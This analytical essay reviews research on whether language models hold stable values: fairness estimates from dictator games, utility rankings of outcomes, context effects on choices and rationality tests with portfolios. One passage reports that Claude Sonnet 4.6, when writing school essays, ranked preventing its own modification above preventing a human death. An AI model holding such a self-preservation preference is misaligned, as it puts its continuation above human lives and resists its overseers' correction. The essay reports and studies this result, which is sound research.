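When they turn from this game to a harder one about job search, Cook and colleagues concede that the formula's flexibility made it possible to "rationalize essentially any observed behavior." With enough noise, any set of offers is compatible with some values of α and β. A good fit therefore doesn't confirm that a model is averse to inequality, because no result could have counted against it.

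They also argue that λ is small and that noise therefore isn't the main explanation of the offers. But their estimates imply that Mistral Small 3.1 would offer exactly half in only about 46% of its replies and 0.4 in another 23%, and that Maverick would choose its best option, an offer of nothing, only about a quarter of the time.

There is a deeper problem, which follows from the algebra. Below half, the value of an offer rises by 2α − 1 for each unit of p. Above half, it falls by 1 + 2β. The softmax divides everything by λ, so the predicted offers depend on only two quantities, (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ. Nobody can recover three unknown numbers from two. Each row of the following table predicts the same offers for Mistral Small 3.1, apart from rounding:

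| α | β | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.53 (published) | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.06 |

Unless the economists imposed a further restriction they don't describe, they can't distinguish an α of 1.53 from one of 0.70 with their data. The data do show whether α is above or below 0.5, but that only restates whether the model tends to offer half or nothing, which the average offers already show. The exact values of α, and the ranking of models from less to more averse, carry little information.

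The sizes are also implausible if taken literally. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the penalty for being ahead is below 1, because someone with a higher figure would burn their own money just to reduce their lead. Eight of the nine estimates are above 1, and OLMo 2's is about 3.7. In the table of values above, Mistral Small 3.1 gets −0.53 from keeping the whole pot, whereas the formula gives 0 if both players get nothing. This implies that the model would rather see $100 destroyed than keep it all, though the economists never offered it that choice.

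The formula also has only one peak, at an offer of either nothing or half. But Cook and colleagues report that several models' offers clustered at both points, depending on the wording. A single α per model can't describe this pattern, and averaging over the wordings hides it.

### Are the models fairer than people?

The economists report that every model they had an estimate for, except Maverick, is notably more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. They had no estimate for Gemma 3. The human figures they use for comparison, which they attribute to Nunnari and Pozzi, are −0.86 and −0.71 in logarithms, or about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β.

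Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. They use Fehr and Schmidt's original notation, in which α is the penalty for being behind (often called envy) and β is the penalty for being ahead (often called guilt). Cook and colleagues swap the letters, so their α measures guilt and applies when the model keeps more than half.

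The average human figure is 0.425 for envy and 0.291 for guilt. Cook and colleagues compared their α with a human figure of 0.42, which matches the one for envy, so they appear to have compared the models' guilt with people's envy. Their other human figure, 0.49, doesn't match either of the main averages.

Correcting the mistake doesn't weaken their claim. Human guilt is lower than the number they used, so the gap between models and people is wider. The December 2022 revision of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, which covers 40 articles, puts guilt slightly higher, at 0.331, and at 0.369 in tasks where the outcome doesn't depend on the other person's choices. All of these figures are below 0.5, and none of the revision's 144 guilt estimates is above 1.

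But the human average for guilt is a poor benchmark for a dictator game. Nunnari and Pozzi calculate that someone with the average guilt of 0.291 who is ahead would spend about €0.41 to raise the other person's earnings by €1. In a dictator game, giving away €1 costs €1, so this person should keep everything, which people generally don't do. Nunnari and Pozzi point out that the formula predicts people will either keep everything or split the money equally in situations where they usually choose something in between.

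One problem is that an average may not describe anyone. Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, which they chose to match earlier experiments, gives 30% of people a guilt of 0, 30% a guilt of 0.25 and 40% a guilt of 0.6. If everyone had the mean guilt of 0.315, their model would predict that nobody gives anything. With the full distribution, it predicts that 40% of people split evenly and 60% keep everything, so the average gift is 20% of the pot.

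A single model is more like one person from this distribution than like the average. Compared with individuals, the models that offer about half behave like the more generous 40% of people. The finding that their guilt is several times the human average mostly reflects how Cook and colleagues estimated it. A fairer test would give people the same three prompts and compare how often people and models offer half.

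Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) found values much closer to the human range in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, an independent study using Fehr and Schmidt's notation. They had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play the ultimatum game 100 times in each configuration, with pots from 2 to 10. Its average offers were between 46% and 48% of the pot across prompts that gave the players male or female identities. They estimated its guilt at 0.542 and its envy at 0.454.

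One study puts a model's guilt just above 0.5 and the other puts most models between about 1.5 and 3.7, although the models in both offered something near half. We would expect this gap if the size of the estimate depends mainly on the method. Corazzini and colleagues inferred guilt from ultimatum offers, which can reflect fear of refusal as well as generosity, so their figure may be too high. A small Google model offers nearly half in one study, while Gemma 3, also from Google, offers nothing in the other. The game, the prompt and the model all differ, so it's hard to say which accounts for the contrast.

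The Federal Reserve paper's introduction also mentions estimates of risk aversion, but its experiments cover only fairness and patience. Corazzini and colleagues come closer to providing them. They gave Qwen, a 32-billion-weight model, choices between gambles and certain payments, and estimated how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. A common estimate for people is 2.25. For Qwen it was 1.54, so the model needed a possible gain about one and a half times the possible loss before it would take an even bet. When only gains were at stake, it was close to neutral about risk. When the prompt gave the model a name and a gender, whether male or female, the weight on losses fell to 0.80, meaning a loss counted for less than an equal gain.

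### Ranking hundreds of outcomes

A fairness estimate describes one trade-off, but Mazeika and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that a model's choices across many unrelated subjects fit together into one ranking. They ask whether language models are "merely parroting opinions" or have coherent value systems that shape their decisions. If a model only repeated opinions from its training text, its answers should often contradict one another, because those opinions come from people who disagree.

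The researchers tested this on 23 models with descriptions of about 500 outcomes. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Many models favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always picks the first option then scores 50–50, which they count as indifference.

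They then gave each outcome o a score that varies randomly around a mean μ(o) with a variance σ²(o). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. Suppose that a cured disease has a mean score of 2, a restored museum 1 and a free holiday 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the cure over the museum 84% of the time, the museum over the holiday 84% of the time, and the cure over the holiday 98% of the time.

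This design avoids the main weakness of the dictator-game estimates, because the answers can contradict the formula. If the model chose the holiday over the cure, no set of scores could fit all three results. The researchers found that the scores predicted choices more accurately as models grew larger. They also examined whether models value gambles consistently, meaning that an even chance of two outcomes is worth the average of their scores.

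Mazeika and colleagues infer that models develop value systems that developers did not explicitly put there. They warn that as models become more autonomous, adjusting their outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them, and they propose changing the underlying scores instead. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, quotes their finding that models have "highly concentrated political values" and coherent preferences about which policies governments should adopt.

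Autenrieth applied the same method to a more recent closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on the subject of AI in teaching. A panel of 23 experts helped him settle on 48 principles for using AI in teaching. For each principle, he wrote three scenarios: one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. The 144 scenarios formed 10,296 pairs, and he put each pair to the model 10 times, five in each order, for a total of 102,960 questions. The fitted scores predicted the model's majority choice in 92.79% of pairs, and 99.78% of the triplets he sampled had no circular preferences, where the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

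A model that chose at random in every pair would still avoid circular preferences in about 75% of triplets, so 99.78% is high but should be compared with 75% rather than zero. The scenarios also make consistency easy. Two-thirds of the pairs compare scenarios of different kinds, such as one that follows a good teaching principle and one that violates another. A model that could only tell good, neutral and bad practice apart would be predictable on all of those pairs. The remaining third, where both scenarios are of the same kind, is a more demanding test.

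The experts disagreed on some questions, including whether an AI should give learners emotional support. Of the 17 who considered this in the final round, one wanted the AI to provide it directly, eight wanted it to notice stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both could be right depending on the context. GPT-5.1's choices favoured emotional responsiveness.

Autenrieth concludes that models can't stay neutral on contested questions. His test format partly guarantees this result because the model has to pick A or B, but a model with no leaning would still divide its answers evenly over ten tries. GPT-5.1 mostly didn't, so it wasn't neutral in the sense of adding no weighting of its own.

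### What a defender of the tool view can still say

The first reply is that a coherent ranking can come from copying. A person who memorises a newspaper's list of the best restaurants can rank them without contradiction, even without having eaten at any of them. Likewise, a large model could reproduce a consistent set of opinions from its training more faithfully than a small one. Larger models may also be more coherent because they interpret the questions better. The rise in coherence with size is good evidence against random parroting, but it doesn't rule out either explanation.

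A second reply is that the method relies on asking a model what it would prefer. Nothing happens after it answers, so the results are more like a survey than a record of purchases. Mazeika and colleagues themselves say they organise "stated preferences." The dictator games have the same limitation, since the model never receives any money. Economists pay their human subjects for this reason, and all the studies that Nunnari and Pozzi collected offered money. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a language model.

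The third reply, from Pitt, is that neither an even split nor a ranking of 500 outcomes shows that a model has values as he defines them. A chess program scores every position it considers with perfect consistency, but few people would say that it endorses keeping its queen. His reply seems right as far as it goes, since the experiments show at most a preference in the economists' sense.

The chess comparison also supports the other side. Someone who thinks a chess program undervalues bishops can often look up the bishop's value and change it. GPT-5.1 comes with no such list of values, and Autenrieth needed more than 100,000 answers to estimate one for teaching alone.

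## The case that tendencies belong to the situation

Autenrieth's 100,000 questions to GPT-5.1 were all bare choices between two teaching scenarios. Some researchers expect that the resulting ranking would have been different if the model had been drafting a school policy or a Reddit post. In their view, a model has no single set of tendencies but produces whatever fits the role and the task, which determine the weighting in its answer.

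The situational view and the tool view both place the weighting outside the model. Defenders of the tool view trace it to the people who chose the training and wrote the instructions, whereas on the situational view it can come from a detail that nobody meant as an instruction, such as the fact that the text will be used in a video script.

### One model, many characters

The argument starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text written by misers, philanthropists, economics lecturers and angry teenagers. A model would predict badly if it continued all of their writing in the same voice, so its predictions have to depend on what sort of writer probably produced the words so far.

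Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The chatbot begins with a range of possible characters, rather than the single part an actor has in a scripted play, and the conversation gradually narrows that range. They call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, terms they credit to a writer called Janus. Each token the model samples selects one of many ways the conversation could continue.

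In the $100 example at the start, the model split the money evenly 73% of the time and kept everything 27% of the time. These results could come from one agent with a mild leaning and some noise. They could equally come from two steady characters, one who always shares and one who never does, with the first appearing more often. Both readings give the same probabilities, so a single round of the game can't separate them. A second round in the same conversation might. If the model has taken on the selfish character, its next answer should be selfish too, whereas a single noisy agent should still share 73% of the time. However, a model that simply repeats its earlier answers would also look like a steady character.

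The Federal Reserve offers that clustered at both nothing and half fit the mixture better than a single noisy agent.

But the role-play account doesn't explain why a model favours certain characters when a request names no role. If two models favour different characters when given the same request of this kind, the difference lies in the models.

### A stand-in for many people

Economists have turned the same idea into a research method. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes treating a language model as a *Homo silicus*, a stand-in for a human subject. The researcher can assign it preferences and information. The paper has gone through several revisions since 2023, and its experiments now use newer models.

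One experiment starts from a 1986 survey question in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and asked it to judge increases to $16, $20, $40 and $100, collecting 100 answers for each combination. The socialist and leftist versions called the increases unfair, while the conservative and libertarian versions were more tolerant. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same. They then asked GPT-4 to invent scenarios that would break the pattern, but the left-leaning versions did not rate price increases as fairer than the right-leaning ones did in any of the tests.

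GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek also played six dictator games from a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin. In these games the player chooses between two fixed allocations, for example 400 for the other person and 600 for herself, or 700 for the other person and 300 for herself. Each model played three roles: someone who cared only about fairness, someone who cared only about the total payoff, and someone who cared only about their own payoff. With few exceptions the models chose accordingly, so the same weights produced different choices depending on the assigned role.

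This is weaker support for the situational view than it may seem. "You only care about your own payoff" is an instruction that settles the trade-off, and a defender of the tool view would also expect a model to follow it. The runs without any character are more informative, because Llama 3 70B tended to be selfish in them while the other three models favoured the larger total, and each model was consistent with itself. If tendencies belonged entirely to the situation, four models in the same situation should have chosen alike.

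But the preference for equal splits that Cook and colleagues found in most of their models doesn't appear here. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, "averse to inequality" may describe how models behave in one kind of dictator game but not in another.

Horton and colleagues also worked out which mix of the three characters best reproduced the human players' choices. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 44% total-maximisers, 56% egoists and no egalitarians. They then sampled characters in each model's proportions and had them play a set of two-stage games that hadn't been used to calculate the mix. The mean squared error against human choices was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the models without characters. The typical error in the predicted share of players choosing an option therefore fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, so the predictions were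 better but still not very good.

### From questionnaires to paired choices

The situational view also grew out of a practical problem with questionnaires. Early studies gave models political compass tests, opinion surveys and personality inventories written for people, and found consistent patterns. Later studies found that the results changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions or the format of the answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the same criticism of tests that measure which culture's values a model shares. Cook and colleagues cite them among the researchers who doubt that current evaluations are reliable.

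If a model's answers change in a regular way with the task, that is evidence of a measurable tendency that depends partly on the task. An unreliable test doesn't provide this evidence. If an answer flips because someone reordered the questions, there may be nothing stable to measure.

Paired choices like those in *Utility Engineering* were meant to remove the noise. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings held when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, capitalised differently, or preceded by unrelated text, but none of these changes gave the model a different task.

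### The same question in five tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the deployment context, meaning the larger task in which a choice is embedded. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or, in the neutral condition, had only the bare question. The researchers used one line before the question to set the context and another after it to tell the model to reason within that context. The model then had up to 768 tokens to reason before choosing A or B. Because neither line included instructions on how to weigh the options, this design tests the situational view better than personas do.

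Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together made over 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

The first experiment followed up an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million paired questions about places and concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues used only 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were subjective (which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture) and two had measurable answers (which is more democratic, and which has a higher life expectancy). Each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order and context.

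Across five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts, a model's choices differed significantly between the two contexts in 111 of 300 comparisons (37%). Chance alone would produce about 15. Rewording the question or changing the temperature had much less effect. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would give.

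Significant shifts were more common on subjective questions (40% of comparisons) than on measurable ones (31%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, shifting in 14 of 20 comparisons on the measurable questions, democracy and life expectancy, but in only 19 of 40 on the subjective ones. Without Claude, the figures are 38% for subjective questions and 21% for measurable ones. Writing for a different audience should not change a model's answer about which country's people live longer, so some of the instability in Claude, the most sensitive model, probably has little to do with values.

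The size of the shifts also matters, because even small differences can be statistically significant in a large sample. Trhlik and colleagues measured the gap between the average ranks of the northern and southern countries. The gap changed between contexts by 0.4 places out of 15 on the measurable questions and by 1.9 on the subjective ones.

Relative to its own average, each of the five models moved towards the Global South when writing a vlog and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. An audit that uses only bare questions therefore measures a model near the northern end of its range. The audit's conclusion also did not hold for Mistral, Qwen and Claude, which all leaned towards the South on the subjective questions.

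### What a life is worth on Reddit

The second experiment repeated *Utility Engineering* on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes in six groups: human lives, money, animals, AI gaining power, world events, and the model's own fate. Trhlik and colleagues fitted scores as Mazeika and colleagues did, but separately for each context, and set the score for "no change" to zero.

The broad ordering of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation is high partly because some outcomes are so extreme that any sensible ranking puts them in the same place. For example, nuclear war is worse than a $100 debt whether the context is a news article or a vlog. Only 7% of the comparisons for world events differed significantly between contexts, compared with 24% for human lives and 34% for animals. Across all the groups, 60.8% of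 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

The scores also imply exchange rates between outcomes. Suppose a model scores saving a life at 3 and winning a million dollars at 1.5 in the bare condition, so that a life is worth two prizes. If the prize scores only 1 when the model is writing a Reddit post, a life is worth three prizes, and the exchange rate has shifted by a factor of 1.5. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median ratio was 2.47, averaged over the models. For money and human life, the ratio was 1.89.

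| Model | Country comparisons that shifted (of 60) | Outcome ranks that shifted | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12.0% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17.4% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29.4% | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 3.68 |

The 2.47 ratio includes estimation error as well as any effect of context, because dividing the largest of five imprecise estimates by the smallest gives a number above 1 even if context makes no difference. Measuring how much is error would require the same ratio from five runs in a single context. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, about 1.55. The largest ratios, such as a factor of 22 at the 90th percentile, are the least reliable, because when an outcome scores close to zero, a tiny change in its score produces a very large exchange rate.

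The most worrying result concerns Claude Sonnet 4.6 and doesn't depend on these ratios. In the school essay, the model ranked preventing its own modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. Testing the model only with bare questions would have missed this. But an evaluator who used only school essays would report that the model puts its own preservation above human lives, which would be false of most of its other work.

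Reddit was the context that moved rankings most. Rankings shifted 39% more between pairs of contexts that included it than between pairs that didn't. The bare question, with no context, came second. Trhlik and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that without context it was formal and full of hedges, much like the reasoning for a school essay. They conclude that a bare question is one more context and shouldn't serve as a baseline. The same broad patterns appeared when the models gave one-token answers without reasoning.

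They acknowledge that their evidence covers only five contexts, all in English, and no legal or medical work. They also can't tell whether context changes something like a preference in the model or only its prediction of what the user wants to read.

### A cloud instead of a point

If answers vary this much, a single score for a model's values loses information. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a model's values as a distribution. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios and converted the answers into positions on ten values, such as power, tradition and self-direction, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They also converted the answers that about 95,000 people gave to the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022 into positions on the same values. Each model appears as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread.

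They use "swing" for the way a model's answers fluctuate and "rigidity" for the way they keep returning to the same centre. On their measure of distance, the two human national groups furthest apart differ by 0.484, and most models are more than 0.484 from even the closest country. About 92% of this gap (in squared distance) comes from the difference in centres and the rest from the difference in spread.

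The clouds are also small, and 11 of 21 representative models had less spread than the least varied human national group. This fits poorly with the strongest version of the role-play view. Horton and colleagues argue that a model trained on millions of people reporting random numbers between 0 and 1 would give any number in that range about equally often, rather than settling on 0.5. By that reasoning, a model trained on the world's opinions should vary about as much as the world's people do. But a country's spread comes from differences between people, and one person answering 150,000 questions would presumably also vary less than their country. The result suggests that a model behaves more like a single agent than a crowd unless someone assigns it characters.

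Models also differ in how much they spread, with a figure of 0.453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.080 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sonnet 4.6 was also the most context-sensitive model in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. It was therefore variable under two quite different methods, though one model is too few to show that they measure the same thing.

Some of the evidence for a rigid centre concerns stable habits that hardly amount to values, such as how a model guesses emojis. In one test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed which emoji belonged with a tweet, five times each at a low temperature. More than half of the queries produced at least one differing answer, but each model still tended to return to one answer, which was often wrong.

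Zhang and colleagues attribute what a model expresses to the combined effect of its weights, the prompt and other outside context, and its reasoning before it answers. This is a compromise between built-in and situational tendencies, and I think the other evidence mostly supports it.

### The dictator game in disguise

The most direct way to test whether a tendency can belong to a situation is to change the situation and keep the payoffs the same. Cook and colleagues call this prompt masking. In one of their scenarios, the user has returned from Japan with yen worth, say, $500 at a currency counter. An acquaintance wants to buy them, and the user can offer a discount, p. If the acquaintance accepts, the user gets (1 − p) × $500. If he refuses, the user exchanges the yen at the counter for the full $500. These are the same payoffs as in their dictator game, so any discount is a gift. In other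 scenarios, a landlord can lower a tenant's rent, or a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer below the market price.

The table compares offers in the plain game, where the model was Player A, with offers in two of the disguises. The model didn't have to explain its choice. The figures are the constants in the economists' regressions, so they leave out small effects of pot size.

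| Model | Plain game | Rent reduction (two versions) | Discount on yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.54 | 0.22 and 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Phi 4 | 0.45 | 0.16 and 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.44 | 0.23 and 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.47 | 0.26 and 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 | 0.00 |

Most offers fell, and the two Llama 4 models offered nothing in both the yen and the currency-trading versions. Cook and colleagues summarise this as a shift towards self-interest as the other party becomes more anonymous and the division more abstract. But Phi 4 advised selling the yen at about half price, which is no less generous than its offer in the plain game, and Gemma 3, which gave nothing as a player, became more generous when the money was rent.

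Some of the differences may come from what the prompts ask. In one of the rent prompts, the tenant asks how large a reduction the landlord will offer. A good forecast of the landlord's behaviour needn't match what the model would choose. The yen prompts ask for advice, and the only plain-game prompt that asks for advice also states that Player A wants the most points. Phi 4 Reasoning offered 0.30 there, so its fall to 0.16 is smaller than the table suggests. The economists also say that the disguises took a lot of trial and error, so a retelling picked at random might have less effect.

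### Inconsistent, or in a different situation?

People do something similar, so the models' behavior doesn't necessarily mean that their fairness is superficial. Cook and colleagues designed the disguises with this in mind, citing experiments in which people gave less in dictator games as the social distance between the players grew. A person might split a windfall with a stranger and then sell her own yen at the market rate without contradicting herself, because the windfall was for both players to divide and the yen belonged to her.

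The results for the yen prompt count against this explanation. In one version the buyer was an acquaintance, and in the other a best friend. If the models responded to social distance as people do, they would have given the friend a bigger discount. For all five models in the table, the difference was 0.02 or less and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This better fits the economists' other suggestion, that disguising the dictator game keeps a model from drawing on academic work about it. A model may reproduce the even split reported in that work when the prompt is recognisably the game, and reproduce what traders do when the prompt describes a currency trade.

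It is also hard to decide when two differently worded questions pose the same choice. If every change of wording creates a new situation, no two answers can contradict each other, and calling a model consistent is meaningless. If changes of wording never do, people are very inconsistent too. The sensible middle course is to treat two wordings as different choices only if the difference gives someone a reason to choose differently.

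By that standard, some shifts are plainly faults. Horton and colleagues asked models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and described one of four possible divisions as the current one. This label multiplied the odds that a model would choose a division over otherwise similar ones by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 1.4 for GPT-4o. People show the same bias, but the label still isn't a good reason to choose a division.

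The deployment contexts are harder to judge. A vlogger and a newspaper might reasonably give different answers about which country has cooler people, but neither has a reason to give a different answer about life expectancy, or to value a death in one region differently. A defender of the models could reply that the model is ghostwriting, and that a ghostwritten article doesn't reveal its writer's views. Trhlik and colleagues leave that possibility open, and it may be right. But it defends the model more than it helps a reader of the article, who gets the same ranking either way.

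### Whether dependence on context is itself a tendency

Defenders of built-in tendencies can argue that a tendency can be a rule that gives a number for each situation, and that the rule would still belong to the model. Water, for example, boils at 100 degrees at sea level and at about 90 degrees at an altitude of 3,000 metres. The boiling point is still a property of water. It depends on pressure in a regular way, so someone who knows the rule can work it out anywhere.

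The evidence for such a rule is fairly good. Writing a vlog moved all five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* the same way, which random variation wouldn't do. The models still differed in whether they leaned toward the North or the South. The simplest description is that each model has its own starting point, which the context shifts. The differences between models without personas in *Homo silicus* fit this description, as do the stable centres that Zhang and colleagues found.

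A believer in the situational view can accept all this and still object that a rule must predict results in cases nobody has tested. Physicists can calculate the boiling point of water on a mountain that nobody has climbed. But nobody could have predicted that a school essay would lead Claude Sonnet 4.6 to put its own preservation above a human life, and the five contexts tested so far give little indication of how a model would choose when writing a legal brief or a medical note. Until someone can predict a model's choices in a new context from its choices in old ones, the rule is closer to a list of measurements. Contrary to the situational view, models do differ in the same situation, but the view is right that a figure for a model's fairness or its valuation of lives means little without the task that produced it.

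## Whether the choices are consistent enough to count as preferences

A model that ranks lives differently in a school essay and a news article could still have a definite preference within each. For economists, that depends on whether its choices in a single setting are consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), cited by Cook and colleagues, was an early test of how models divide budgets when the options involve risk, time, other people's payoffs or ordinary goods. The models' choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's. Newer, more demanding tests have had mixed results.

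### What consistency requires

Economists test for consistency with a handful of rules, most of which sound obvious:

- Choices should be transitive. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice.
- A better option should beat a worse one. A cautious investor should never take a 6% return over an 8% return that carries less risk.
- Labels and order shouldn't matter. Someone who picks fund A over fund B should pick the same fund after the two swap letters.
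- An inferior extra option shouldn't matter. A diner who prefers the fish to the steak shouldn't switch to the steak because the kitchen also has a burnt one.

The usual argument for transitivity is that a chooser who violates it can lose money without limit. Suppose a model manages someone's savings and prefers fund X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, strongly enough to pay $10 for each switch. It starts with X. A dealer offers Z in exchange for X and $10, then Y for Z and $10, then X for Y and $10. The model accepts every trade, so the saver ends up with her original fund and $30 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

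Economists call this a money pump, and Buchanan and Foster give it as a reason to test models before delegating to them. A person would probably notice the pattern by the second round, but a model that receives each trade as a separate request might not, because it has no record of the earlier ones.

The other failures also cost money, though less dramatically. If the order of the options affects the choice, whoever writes the list has influence over it, and a seller will want to be listed first. A seller can also add an inferior option on purpose if its presence can change the choice.

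A single reply is weak evidence of what a model tends to do, so Buchanan and Foster define a model as preferring X to Y if it gives X the higher probability. They then apply the rules to those probabilities.

### Twelve models and a menu of portfolios

Researchers tested seven models with public weights and five closed ones in June 2026. Each question offered two portfolios, described only by expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to reply with A or B. Returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For the closed models, the researchers mostly repeated each question 20 to 50 times.

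In the table, a transitivity score of 1 means the model never produced a cycle. The "identical options" score is 1 if the model splits its choices evenly between two copies of the same portfolio and 0 if it always picks the same letter. The "inferior option" score is 1 if adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, leaves the odds between the original two unchanged. The last column gives each model's estimated risk aversion, β.

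| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Inferior option | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.0031 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.0033 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.0048 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.0079 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.0091 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.0114 |
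| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |

The table leaves out two tests on which all twelve models scored 1. In the dominance test, every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to a worse one. The other tested continuity, the requirement that preferences change gradually. The researcher starts with a good, a middling and a bad portfolio, which the model prefers in that order, and improves the bad one in small steps until it matches the good one. At some point, the model should be indifferent between the improved portfolio and the middling one. But Buchanan and Foster checked only that the model tended to choose the middling portfolio at some steps and the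 improved one at others. A model that flipped abruptly between two neighbouring steps would also pass, so the continuity score is weak evidence that preferences change gradually.

Transitivity is high but not perfect. The score is how often a model that chose X over Y and Y over Z also chose X over Z. Buchanan and Foster's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so that model contradicted itself in about one chain in seven. Choosing between X and Z at random would score about 0.5, so all twelve models did much better than chance.

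These transitivity scores make the models look somewhat more coherent than they are in use. The researchers, like Mazeika and colleagues, averaged the answers over both orders of the options. This cancels any advantage an option gets from being listed first, but a user who asks for advice gets an answer based on only one order.

The identical-options test shows how large that bonus can be. Llama 3.1 (8B) did best, with a score of 0.836, which corresponds to choosing one of the two letters about 58% of the time. Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.05, so they picked the same letter almost every time. Among the open models, all but Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

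The inferior-option scores are the lowest overall after the researchers correct for position. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds between the original two portfolios changing by a factor of about 15 when an inferior third portfolio is added. If a model chose the first of two portfolios 73% of the time, a change of that size would raise the figure to 98% or cut it to 15%.

However, this score partly measures how decisive a model is. Buchanan and Foster estimate how far a model's logits move for each point of difference in V, the value of a portfolio, with returns in percentage points. The estimate is about 1.5 for Gemma 4 and only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 (8B), so a small change in V shifts Gemma 4's odds a lot but barely affects Llama's. In points of V, the third portfolio moves Gemma 4 by roughly 1.8 and Llama 3.1 (8B) by roughly 4.2, which reverses their ranking. This conversion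 is rough because it starts from average scores, but it suggests that Llama's 0.920 reflects weak preferences more than stable ones.

### How averse to risk the models are

All twelve estimates of β are positive, so every model is risk averse. Buchanan and Foster write returns as whole percentages, which makes β a hundred times smaller than it would be with decimals, so the break-even value of 1.67 in the earlier example becomes 0.0167. Every model's β is below that, so each should take the 12% return with a 20% standard deviation over the 5% return with a 10% standard deviation.

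Raising the riskier portfolio's standard deviation to 30% divides the models. Written out in full, the earlier formula for a portfolio's value is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

For the safer portfolio, σ² + μ² is 100 + 25 = 125. For the riskier one, it is 900 + 144 = 1,044. The riskier portfolio has a return 7 points higher, so the break-even β is 7 / (1,044 − 125), or about 0.0076.

| Model | β | V of 5% return, 10% deviation | V of 12% return, 30% deviation |
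|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

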